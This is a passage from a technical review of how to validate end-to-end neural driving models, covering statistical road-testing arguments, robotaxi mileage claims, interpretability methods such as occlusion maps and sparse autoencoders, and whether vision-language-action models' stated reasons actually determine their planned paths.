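| High-yield routes | None, though some helps | Yes, if the team knows which routes are hard for the model |
| Splitting hazardous behaviour | None to complete, depending on the trigger | Yes, if the trigger is visible from outside |
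| Extreme value analysis | None to complete, depending on the measure | Yes, with an external measure such as distance to a pedestrian |
| Scenario-based testing | None on a test track, up to complete in simulation | Yes |
| Redundancy between channels | Complete | Not within a single network |
| Virtual field test | Complete | Only in part, because recordings do not react |

"Internal knowledge" here means access to code and to the signals between components. The developer of an end-to-end model has access to all the network's weights but may not know what any of them do. For example, one of the most promising ways to split hazardous behaviour in an emergency braking system is to count false predictions of a collision, which are much more frequent than false braking, and then estimate how often they lead to false braking. This method can't be used on PilotNet because it has no collision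 predictions to count.

In sequential testing, the developer checks the evidence continuously, so an event does not automatically end the test. This method rarely shortens the minimum distance. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 1% significance, the usual version has a shorter minimum distance than the event-free test only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

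Bayesian statistics starts from a belief about the event rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the required distance is again 30 million km. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to low rates and reduces the distance to 19 million km for the same car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to turn earlier experience into a prior.

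Testers choose high-yield routes to expose the car to difficult conditions, which biases the results. A correction called importance sampling removes this bias. If low sun is ten times as common on the test route as in normal driving, each event in low sun counts as a tenth of an event. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied this correction to road testing, but it is established in simulation. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two sampling methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing found none. The testers deliberately gave the truck's planner wrong positions for other road users. An end-to-end model has no such input, so a tester would have to alter the sensor data, which consist of far more numbers.

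*From Research to Practice* (2026) describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million failure, for instance, becomes six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. The method treats the driving system as a black box, but practitioners told the researchers that scenarios with many parameters limit its use.

Extreme value analysis estimates the frequency of collisions from the frequency of near misses. In studies of human driving, its estimates were consistent with accident statistics and required much less driving data, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method assumes that collisions are the far end of the same distribution as near misses. That may be wrong for a network that normally stops well short of pedestrians but does not respond at all to one in an unfamiliar costume, because its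 near misses would give no evidence of that failure.

Scenario-based testing repeats the clause 10 risk calculation for each type of scenario and adds up the expected events. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how many scenarios are enough. They also report that behaviour does not always change smoothly between tested values, which is a key assumption.

Virtual field tests run new software on old recordings. They work well for checking whether an emergency system would have braked for no reason, but less well for a model that drives continuously, because the tests are open-loop.

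Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of these approaches can fully replace field testing. Even scenario-based testing needs road data to show that the scenarios are complete. They quote a draft ISO specification on automated driving, which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as level 2 systems. They note that applying the level 2 calculation to higher levels would instead require driving an infeasible distance.

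### The case for counting events

The event-free formula has no terms for how the car works, so it applies equally to PilotNet, UniAD, a driving VLA or a modular car. An assessor who uses it does not have to decide whether glare or the habits of dazzled drivers caused a late reaction. If the test kilometres are a random sample of future driving, unknown scenarios occur in the test as often as they will later, and nobody has to list them. This is a considerable advantage for a network that is hard to specify and explain, and no other method in clause 11 has it to the same degree.

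Robotaxi operators have now driven enough miles to make this argument in practice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company's safety data show that its cars are making roads safer where they operate. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest comparison with human drivers. Gizmodo reports that Waymo's figures for the first 127 million miles were 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 81% fewer injuries, but adds that much of the underlying data comes from Waymo.

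These comparisons show that a large operator can measure crash rates directly, though they do not prove that a particular model meets a particular criterion. Waymo's published milestones imply that its cars drove very roughly 30 million miles in the first two months of 2026. At that pace, its cars would cover 30 million km in less than six weeks.

### Events too rare to measure

A developer who has not yet released a car has no such fleet. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that predicting very low accident rates from road testing alone would require an infeasible amount of driving. Popov and colleagues add that trial driving before mass deployment may also put the public at risk.

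The fatality rate is hard to measure, even for Waymo. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses one fatal failure per 100 million miles as the level of an average human driver. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this level requires 300 million miles without a fatal failure. Driving 200 million miles would give at most 86% confidence.

Rare scenarios can also be numerous. Suppose a car has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each of which causes an event once per billion kilometres. Together they cause one event per million kilometres. In 30 million km the car would have about 30 events, nearly all with different causes. The car would correctly fail a statistical test, but fixing all 30 weaknesses would reduce its event rate by only 3%. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, describes a similar pattern in real fleets. In *Robotaxi Scaling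 Is Just Beginning*, he expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of unusual situations into real problems. His examples for a fleet of around 100 cars include wet concrete and towed vehicles.

One reply is to combine road testing with other evidence. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few defensible beliefs instead of a complete prior distribution, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the beliefs on verified aspects of the learning algorithm's behaviour, or on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. This weakens the case for black-box testing, because the reduction in test distance comes from knowing something about the system.

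Another reply is to release cars in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation so far justifies a limited amount of further operation. In a simple version that treats all event rates as equally likely at the start, a fleet that has driven 30 million km without an event has a 91% chance of driving another 3 million km without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another 30 million km without one. Small steps limit the risk, but the public still bears it while the evidence accumulates.

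### Conditions that change

Past driving supports a prediction only if future conditions are similar. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, raises this objection about new cities and changing software. It also criticizes the comparisons with human drivers, because miles without passengers lower the number of injuries by leaving fewer people to hurt, and because some human benchmarks come from the unusual traffic of the Covid period. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether its mileage total, announced in December 2026, includes driving under human supervision. Without that information, nobody can use the figure in the formula.

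Evidence gathered under old conditions can still count when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through the winter and now faces the summer. In its illustrative example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter evidence adds less and less.

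The method is suitably cautious, but the 90% comes from a human judgement about which scenarios are difficult. Rain and darkness are sensible choices for a human driver, but a learned driver may do poorly in other conditions, as PlanT 2.0 did at the construction site without cones. If a network performs poorly in sharp summer shadows, summer could be more dangerous than a rainier season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed, so their calculation does not cover a retrained network.

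### Missing coverage criteria

Testers use coverage criteria to choose inputs and decide when to stop. A common criterion for ordinary software is that the tests run every branch of the program. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists similar criteria for driving, based on coverage of scenarios, situations or requirements. A team can calculate such measures for an end-to-end model, but covering 95% of a list of scenarios gives little information about scenarios missing from the list.

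*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that many test methods assume a driving system is rational, meaning that if it passes a difficult test it also passes easier ones. For instance, a car that stops for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead should also stop for one at 15 m. Coverage criteria also assume determinacy, meaning that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one state would also complete it from every intermediate state. When Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots, most lacked these properties. They conclude that strong guarantees are currently impossible and that developers should design autopilots to have both properties.

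Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, applied this criticism to mileage claims in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao [肖], 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*). Some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which Sifakis called a pseudo-claim in technical terms. He argued that simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. He added that without coverage criteria there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe.

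His criticism of simulated mileage is convincing. A simulator produces whatever mixture of scenarios its designers choose, so a billion easy miles may provide less evidence than a thousand hard ones. His broader claim goes too far if it includes real roads. A random sample of real driving can put an upper bound on the average rate of events without any coverage criterion, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without interviewing every kind of voter. But the bound applies only to driving like the sample, and, as in clause 10, a low average can hide a systematic failure. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* therefore treats a lower overall rate of severe harm as a starting point for safety.

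Sifakis, who advises the Chinese ride-hailing company Caocao Mobility, suggests verifying each kind of driving manoeuvre separately. He counts about 15 kinds and acknowledges that their combinations are harder to verify. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, before any variation in weather or traffic. To test fewer combinations, a team needs a reason to believe that the network responds to some of them in the same way, and event counts cannot provide that reason.

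## Explaining one decision from the network's inputs and internal states

A team could treat two scenarios alike if it knew that the network acts for the same reason in both. Engineers learn the reasons for a modular car's decisions partly from its design. For an end-to-end driving model, they have to experiment on the network's inputs or examine its internal states, and both are difficult.

### From a tested scene to an untested one

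Suppose a model has stopped for a pedestrian beside a white van, and the developer wants to count this as evidence about a grey van on another street. The argument has four premises:

1. The car behaved acceptably in the tested scene.
2. It did so because the network responded to a particular feature of the scene, such as a person close to the car's path.
3. The untested scene has that feature too.
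4. Nothing else in the untested scene prevents the same response.

The test establishes the first premise, the second requires an explanation of the decision, and a description of the new scene usually settles the third. No explanation of a past decision can fully establish the fourth, because a new kind of glare could still hide the person. But if an explanation shows that the network responds to people, the team can concentrate on conditions that hide people or change how they look.

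In a modular car, separate elements supply much of the second premise. The detector lists a person, the planner's code brakes for people in the path, and an engineer can delete the person from the list and check that the braking stops. If the list doesn't include the van's colour, colour can affect the decision only through the detector, which the team can test on pictures of many vans. An end-to-end model has no list that a team can rely on in this way.

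Explanations would have three main uses in SOTIF work. After a failed test, an explanation could identify which part of the scene was the triggering condition. After a passed test, it could reveal that the car did the right thing for the wrong reason, such as braking for the stripes of a crossing and not for the person on it. Explanations could also help investigators analyse incidents. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. Investigators would want to know whether the car had detected her and whether it braked. The car's ordinary records could show whether it braked. To help establish whether it had detected her, the paper proposes a log that pairs each action with an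 explanation.

Such a log could mislead investigators if its explanations were only plausible, meaning that people find them convincing. "The car braked for the pedestrian" is plausible whenever a car stops in front of a pedestrian, but it isn't faithful if the car braked for the stripes. A reviewer is unlikely to question an explanation that sounds right, so a safety case needs evidence that the log's explanations are faithful.

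A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Atakishiyev and colleagues found global explanations scarce in end-to-end driving and cite only one example, a testing method based on how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. The argument about vans needs something in between, because the reason has to hold for a group of scenes. A team could get this by repeating a local explanation on scenes drawn at random from the group. If the pedestrian determines the braking in all of 59 such scenes, the team can be 95% confident that this holds for at least 95% of the group.

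### Whether behaviour is enough

One objection is that a team doesn't need to know why the network made a decision. Nobody inspects a human driver's brain before issuing a licence, and the event counts of clause 11 put an upper bound on the rate of hazardous behaviour whatever the network responds to. If the test driving is representative, a network that brakes only for stripes will fail during testing in places without them.

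This is correct for a long enough test on representative roads, but developers often rely on much shorter tests. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, show how little we can learn from a high benchmark score. They replaced the current scene input of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. These memories contain the road layout and typical conditions there, but not the current traffic or traffic-light colours. The researchers then fine-tuned the planner to use the memories and scored it on the first version of NAVSIM.

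| Planner | Information about the scene | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None | 20.7 |
| Small network | The car's own motion and route command | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras | The car's own motion and route command | 72.9 |
| DrivoR with memories | The same, plus earlier drives at that place | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with cameras | The car's own motion, route command and current view | 93.7 |

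The planner with memories could not detect any current road users, yet it scored higher than UniAD did with cameras (83.4). It drove more cautiously where traffic is usually dense, which helped it avoid collisions. In most of the red-light and crosswalk stops the researchers examined, the car was already braking when the test began.

The experiment shows that a planner can score above 90 without seeing any traffic. It doesn't show that the ordinary, camera-based DrivoR ignores traffic, because the version with memories had extra training. The same change caused much larger losses on Bench2Drive, so a harder behavioural test does help. Behaviour can also be evidence of a planner's reasons if a team changes one thing at a time and watches the response, as several of the methods below do. Behaviour is therefore good evidence, as the objection says, but a pass rate alone is not enough.

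### Causal confusion and shortcuts

Imitation can teach a network the wrong reason for an action. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics-grounded audit of driving planners, credits de Haan and colleagues with establishing this in 2019. Their example is a brake-indicator light that is on in recordings whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the driver almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never start braking. The network mistakes an effect of braking for a cause, an error called causal confusion. Because of this error, giving a network more information can make it drive worse.

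The car's own recent motion can mislead a network in the same way, and in open-loop tests it can reveal the correct answer. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several remedies, including randomly withholding past motion during training, as the developers of the ChauffeurNet model did.

More recent models still learn shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right action in the training data but aren't the reason it is right. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved the parts of a simulated construction site around and recorded the path their planner chose. The planner, also called PlanT 2.0, swerved even when the whole site was in the opposite lane or beside the road. It had learned a fixed reaction to cones, wherever they stood. The same planner later failed in *Fail2Drive* when the traffic cones were removed.

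The researchers also started the car closer to the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 didn't make its lane change any steeper, so the planned path ran into the obstacle. They attribute this to the training data, in which a rule-based driver always changed lanes in much the same way. A safety team could list lane changes that have to start unusually late as a triggering condition. The conclusions are clear because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects, which rules out poor perception as the cause. With camera images, the same experiments would be much harder to run and interpret.

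Camera-based models have similar problems. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes causal confusion in end-to-end models to biases in the training data and proposes a different training method. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

### Gradient and occlusion maps

A gradient map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel. If $b$ is the braking in the planned path and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map displays

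$$g_i=\left|\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Calculating the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) found no notable use of plain gradients in end-to-end driving. Researchers had instead used VisualBackProp, which takes little computation to estimate which pixels most influence the driving decision.

An occlusion map uses larger changes. A tester covers one part of the input, runs the network again and measures how far the planned path moves:

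$$r_i=\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})\rVert,$$

where $f(x)$ is the planned path for the full input and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$.

In the scenario with the van on the street at low sun, a team could map how strongly each pixel influenced braking in every frame after the pedestrian appears. If the pedestrian's pixels had no influence for the first half-second and a strong influence afterwards, the maps would confirm that the network responded late. The team still could not tell from the maps whether glare had hidden the pedestrian or the network had learned from dazzled drivers to react late, because in both cases the pedestrian's pixels would have no influence at first.

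The low sun is hard to show on a heat map because it changes the whole image. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) lists lighting and weather among the conditions that heat maps display badly. It also reports that the structure of one network produced high values in the middle of the image, which could hide the real signal. A heat map also shows only where the network is sensitive, so a bright patch over the pedestrian could mean that the network responds to a person, a dark coat or a shadow on the road.

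The usual check on a map is a deletion test. As *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes it, the tester removes pixels in steps of 5%, starting with those the map ranks highest, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss when pixels are removed in random order. Accuracy should fall much faster with a faithful map than with the random order. An insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order as the map's ranking. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) uses deletion to evaluate maps for a network that predicts driving actions, and warns against judging maps by eye because people are biased towards simple ones.

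*EvalAttAI* points out that deletion tests also have a weakness, because the network's training images had no missing pixels. If a tester covers the pedestrian with a black rectangle, the network may respond to the rectangle as an obstacle and keep braking. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the pedestrian had no influence.

Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting objects inside the network. They studied SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents each detected road user as a separate vector. They set one vector at a time to zero, reran only the planning part, and measured the relative change in the path. Across 81 frames, the average influence was 0.046 for road users that could physically affect the car and 0.005 for those that could not. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame had an average influence of 0.048, so in some frames the plan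 depended as much on an irrelevant road user as on a typical relevant one.

An influence score alone therefore can't show whether the influence is justified. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated benchmark with planted shortcuts, such as braking for mailboxes. Flagging the most influential objects caught 92% of the shortcuts, but only 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts. They then added a physical check based on the time to a possible collision, the object's position relative to the car's path, and the type of object. With this check, 95% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, and the method still caught 89% of the shortcuts.

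The physical check would classify the parked van as irrelevant because a stationary van outside the car's path has almost no chance of being hit. If the model slowed down because the van might hide a pedestrian, the audit could flag this sensible caution as a shortcut. Before using the check, a team would have to extend it to account for areas hidden from the car.

### Attention maps

Many newer models use attention, a mechanism that takes a weighted mixture of information from different parts of the image. A planner that forms a query vector $q$ gives image patch $i$ the weight

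$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

and passes on the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors the network computes for the patch, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k_i$. An attention map displays the weights over the image. It usually costs little, because the network computes the weights anyway, although SparseDrive uses a faster form of the calculation that doesn't expose them.

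The weights leave out the values $v_i$ that they multiply. For example, if each value is a single number, the planner might put a weight of 0.6 on a patch of road whose value is 0.5 m/s² of braking, and 0.2 on a pedestrian whose value is 20 m/s². The road then contributes 0.3 m/s² and the pedestrian 4 m/s², but the road appears three times as bright on the map. The patches may also have exchanged information in earlier layers, so the vector for a patch of kerb could carry information about the pedestrian. A bright spot on the pedestrian shows that the planner used that patch, but not that it braked because of it.

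Researchers can run deletion and insertion tests on attention maps too. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares raw attention with several other maps on a general vision-language model, removing or restoring 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. Its own saliency method matched or outperformed the others. Such a comparison helps a team choose a map, but the best map may still be too unreliable for a safety case.

Attention maps can also be unreadable. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that maps from the CIL++ model were "far from human-readable" even when the model drove perfectly. The researchers added a training objective that steers attention towards vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings, and the maps became intuitive. This may also improve the driving, but it makes the map weaker evidence that the planned path depends on the highlighted objects, because training rewards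 the network for attending to them regardless.

### Features inside the network

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as wet roads and the backs of trucks. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate the driving model's internal state $x$ as

$$x\approx Dz,$$

where each column of $D$ is a learned pattern and most entries of $z$ are zero. Each entry of $z$ measures how strongly one pattern, called a feature, is present. Researchers label a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. They test its influence by changing its value and letting the rest of the driving model finish its calculation.

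Motzkus and Bernhard examined the internal features of GTRS, a model that scores many candidate paths on separate criteria, including collisions, progress and compliance with traffic lights. They used 256 features, with at most 64 active at a time. To measure a feature's effect on a score, they replaced its value with its average over the data. Features for "car ahead" affected every score, including traffic-light compliance. Cars often queue at lights, so the network had learned to use the car in front as a clue to whether it had to stop at the light.

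Testers can use this kind of finding to choose their next test. If the network's response to traffic lights depends partly on the car ahead, the tester should test red lights with no car ahead. Even a wrong explanation can be useful here, because the test will show whether the car stops.

Internal features might also show whether the late braking in low sun comes from detecting the pedestrian late or responding late. Suppose a feature for pedestrians becomes active as soon as the pedestrian appears, but the planned path doesn't change for another half-second. The glare can't have hidden the pedestrian completely, so the team should look for a cause of the slow response, such as training on recordings of dazzled drivers. If the feature also becomes active late, the problem is more likely to be in detection. The team would first have to remove the pedestrian from the image and check that the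 feature is no longer active, because it might be responding to the edge of the van.

The evidence for such labels is still weak. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a small planner that takes one camera image, a route command and the past four seconds of the car's motion. They edited images to turn green lights red, add stop signs or add pedestrians, and noted which features changed. They then increased the same features directly and measured the change in braking. If a feature that responds to a red light also causes the car to stop, the two measurements should agree. The two measurements agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between their sizes was only 0.17, so the response to the image accounted for about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking.

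Groups of features identified the route command (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, but the command is one of the network's inputs, so this accuracy requires only that the features preserve it. When Gagvani and colleagues combined different images, commands and past motions, the command and past motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The exact share depends on which inputs they combined, but for this planner an explanation based only on the image would be incomplete.

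Another difficulty is that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network. The one Motzkus and Bernhard selected reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the internal state, but when they passed its output to the rest of GTRS, the driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496. The missing 0.5% evidently affected some decisions, and an explanation based on the autoencoder's features would leave it out.

### Counterfactual images

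A counterfactual image differs from the original in one respect, such as a missing pedestrian. The tester runs the network on both images and compares the planned paths. Atakishiyev and colleagues show an example in which removing a pedestrian changes the output from "Stop" to "Go". In tests by Gagvani and colleagues, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

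This method comes closest of those here to establishing the second premise, because it tests a cause directly. On the street with the van, a team could remove the pedestrian, then restore the pedestrian and remove the glare, without repeating the drive under an overcast sky. The team could also change the colour of the van and the pedestrian's coat to find out whether it can treat those scenes as one group.

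The comparison depends on the quality of the edit. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for removing an object from video. Software finds the object and follows it through the video, and people correct the outlines by hand. The researchers tried three editing tools and asked five people to rate the results. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers then discarded edits with visible faults, such as a red glow left by the tail lights of a removed car.

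A network may still respond to traces of an edit that people can't see. As a precaution, the team can make the same kind of edit to an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a bin on the far pavement. If that also changes the braking, the team can't attribute the effect to the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues measure how much the path changes when they blank the cameras completely, which provides another reference point. If the path barely changes even then, it would give little information about any single object.

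Some edits unavoidably change more than one thing. If a tester removes the van, the image has to show whatever was behind it, which may include the pedestrian. The car might then brake earlier because the pedestrian is visible sooner, or drive faster because nothing hides the pavement any more. Realistic editing can also limit what the team learns. Gagvani and colleagues' software adds pedestrians only where they fit the scene, for example where it detects a crosswalk. The resulting images are believable, but the image pairs provide no evidence about pedestrians who step out where there is no crossing.

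### Time, redundant causes and acceptable alternatives

A driving decision develops over many frames. SimLingo's collision with the child in *Safe2Drive* depended mainly on the speed it had chosen before the child was visible, so no map of the last frame could show the main cause. The car's motion also reflects earlier decisions. If a tester removes a pedestrian from one image but the recorded motion still shows the car braking, the network may keep braking because of that motion.

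Removing an object consistently requires editing every frame and camera view that the model uses. For one driving VLA, Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 outlines for 157 objects, or more than eight per object. Most studies simplify the problem. Guo and colleagues reset SparseDrive's memory before each frame, and Gagvani and colleagues tested only in open loop, so their results give little information about reasons that build up over several seconds.

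Often more than one thing in a scene is enough to make the car brake. Let $p=1$ if a pedestrian is in the path and $c=1$ if the car ahead is braking, and suppose the model's braking in m/s² is

$$b=8\min(1,\,p+c).$$

When both objects are present, deleting either one leaves the braking at 8 m/s², so occlusion gives each an influence of zero, although together they account for all the braking. A tester would have to delete both at once to discover this. SparseDrive's planner considers 50 detected road users, which makes 1,225 pairs to test, and testing pairs may not be enough. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't cover shortcuts spread thinly over many objects.

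Shapley values divide the credit more sensibly. They average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added, which gives the pedestrian and the car ahead 4 m/s² each. But an exact calculation requires the network's output for every combination of causes. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study that used Shapley values for a car-following task with five inputs, which have 32 combinations. Fifty road users have more than a quadrillion, so a team would have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

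Several actions may be acceptable in the same situation. A car could brake behind an obstacle or steer around it, and a planner that scores candidate paths may rate the two almost equally. Changing the colour of a parked car could then switch the planner's choice and move the planned path by metres. An occlusion map would show that the parked car was very important, even though the change of path would make no difference to safety.

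It helps to explain the score of a particular path, not just which path the model selected. In one scene, Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the path the model chose, which went straight on. It is therefore useful to ask why the model preferred one path to a specific alternative, such as passing the van at 40 km/h rather than at 25 km/h.

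### Whether explanations help testers

Explaining a network's decisions could save engineers time. Eris and Wagner (2025), in *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification*, say that teams often spend hours or even days going through log files to diagnose an unexpected manoeuvre. They propose a testing tool that would generate scenarios, assess the results and answer engineers' questions through a chatbot. They plan to evaluate it with industry experts but report no measured time savings.

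The sample explanation also shows why the tool would be harder to build for an end-to-end model. It attributes late braking to a lidar misclassification that the system relied on over the camera, and lists a confidence value for each sensor. A modular car can record those values, but a model that turns images directly into a path may have nothing equivalent to record, so the tool would depend on the less certain methods described above.

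Other studies measure benefits to the driving model rather than to the people testing it. Gagvani and colleagues used their readable features to correct the planner's choice of path, which reduced the average position error by 3.44%. Using the raw internal state instead achieved 80% of that improvement. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features that seemed harmful. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, but the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538 because the car became more cautious. Neither result shows that these features help engineers find faults sooner.

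A controlled trial could measure whether explanations help engineers find faults in a driving model. Researchers could train several models with known shortcuts, such as braking for mailboxes, and give engineers a fixed time to find them. All the engineers would have the usual logs and simulator, and half would also have explanations of the models' decisions. The trial should include models without planted shortcuts, to count false alarms, and some convincing but wrong explanations, to measure how often these lead engineers to stop looking too early.

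## Explanations in words from vision-language driving models

A vision-language-action (VLA) driving model can output a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian entering the road" along with its planned path. If the sentence is faithful, meaning it names what determined the path, an engineer learns the reason for a decision without heat maps or edited images. Researchers have tested faithfulness by changing the sentence and measuring how far the path moves. The effect ranges from almost nothing to enough to cause a crash, depending on the model.

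### How a VLA produces text and a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, which converts camera images and the car's recent motion into a sequence of tokens. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason then adds reasoning text to the sequence, one token at a time. A second network, the path decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second. A simple model of the car's motion turns these pairs into waypoints. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

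The decoder can use the text, but it can also use everything that came before it. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, each layer of the decoder has access to stored vectors for the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as for the reasoning. If $o$ is what the model observes, $z$ the text and $a$ the path, then

$$p(a,z\mid o)=p(z\mid o)\;p(a\mid z,o).$$

Because the last term includes $o$, the network can choose an action without relying on the text. It might learn to brake because the text contains the word "pedestrian", because the images show a pedestrian, or because the car was already slowing down.

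Other VLAs connect text and path differently. According to Manalu and colleagues, AutoVLA outputs the path as more tokens after the text. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, then gives its planner a learned vector instead of the answers.

Guan and colleagues distinguish language used in training, in planning and in explaining a decision afterwards. In DiMA, which belongs to the first group, a large language model helps train a vision-based planner that can then drive without it. Alpamayo, AutoVLA and ORION produce text before the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some other designs produce text and path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text, so the text may only explain the action after the fact. An assessor needs to know which design produced an explanation such as "slowing for pedestrian", which the wording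 alone does not show, because text can help determine a path only if the model produces it first.

### Stated reasons as validation evidence

A team can extend a passed test from a white van to a grey one only if it knows that the car braked because of the pedestrian. NVIDIA lists human-readable reasons and run-time cross-checks among the advantages of reasoning in text. If the reasons were faithful, a team could search millions of logged sentences, group the scenes by stated reason and test a few from each group. This would take far less work than editing pedestrians out of video.

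The plan works only if the text helps determine the path. The text must also respond to what is on the road, or a car could brake because the text mentions a pedestrian who isn't there.

### DriveMind: planning without the reasoning text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind to test whether planning depends on reasoning. It has about 50,000 samples of real driving, each with reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which was given the true positions of objects and the path the human driver took. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, with different parts of the data left out, and scored each version on 2,800 scenarios. In the table, "vehicle data" means the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal, all supplied as text.

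| What the model had | Open-loop score at 3 s | Closed-loop score at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and vehicle data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, vehicle data without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, navigation goal only | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Images and reasoning, no vehicle data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

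Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the scores. Only removing the vehicle data lowered them sharply. Like the camera-free planners on NAVSIM, a model can apparently score well over a few seconds by continuing what the car was already doing.

The rows compare separately trained models, so they show that learning to produce reasons didn't improve planning, but not that a model trained to produce reasons ignores them. Song and colleagues tested this too, by replacing the decision in one model's text with an incompatible decision from another scenario. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene lowered it only to 92.27, so this model's planning depended about as little on its cameras as on its reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about VLAs that do use their cameras. A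 planning score can also stay the same when the path changes, since two different paths may both be safe.

Another test provides more direct evidence of a disconnect between the text and the path. The researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a merge from the left looked like a merge from the right. In every output they inspected, the text still contained a correct argument for going one way, but the path went the other way.

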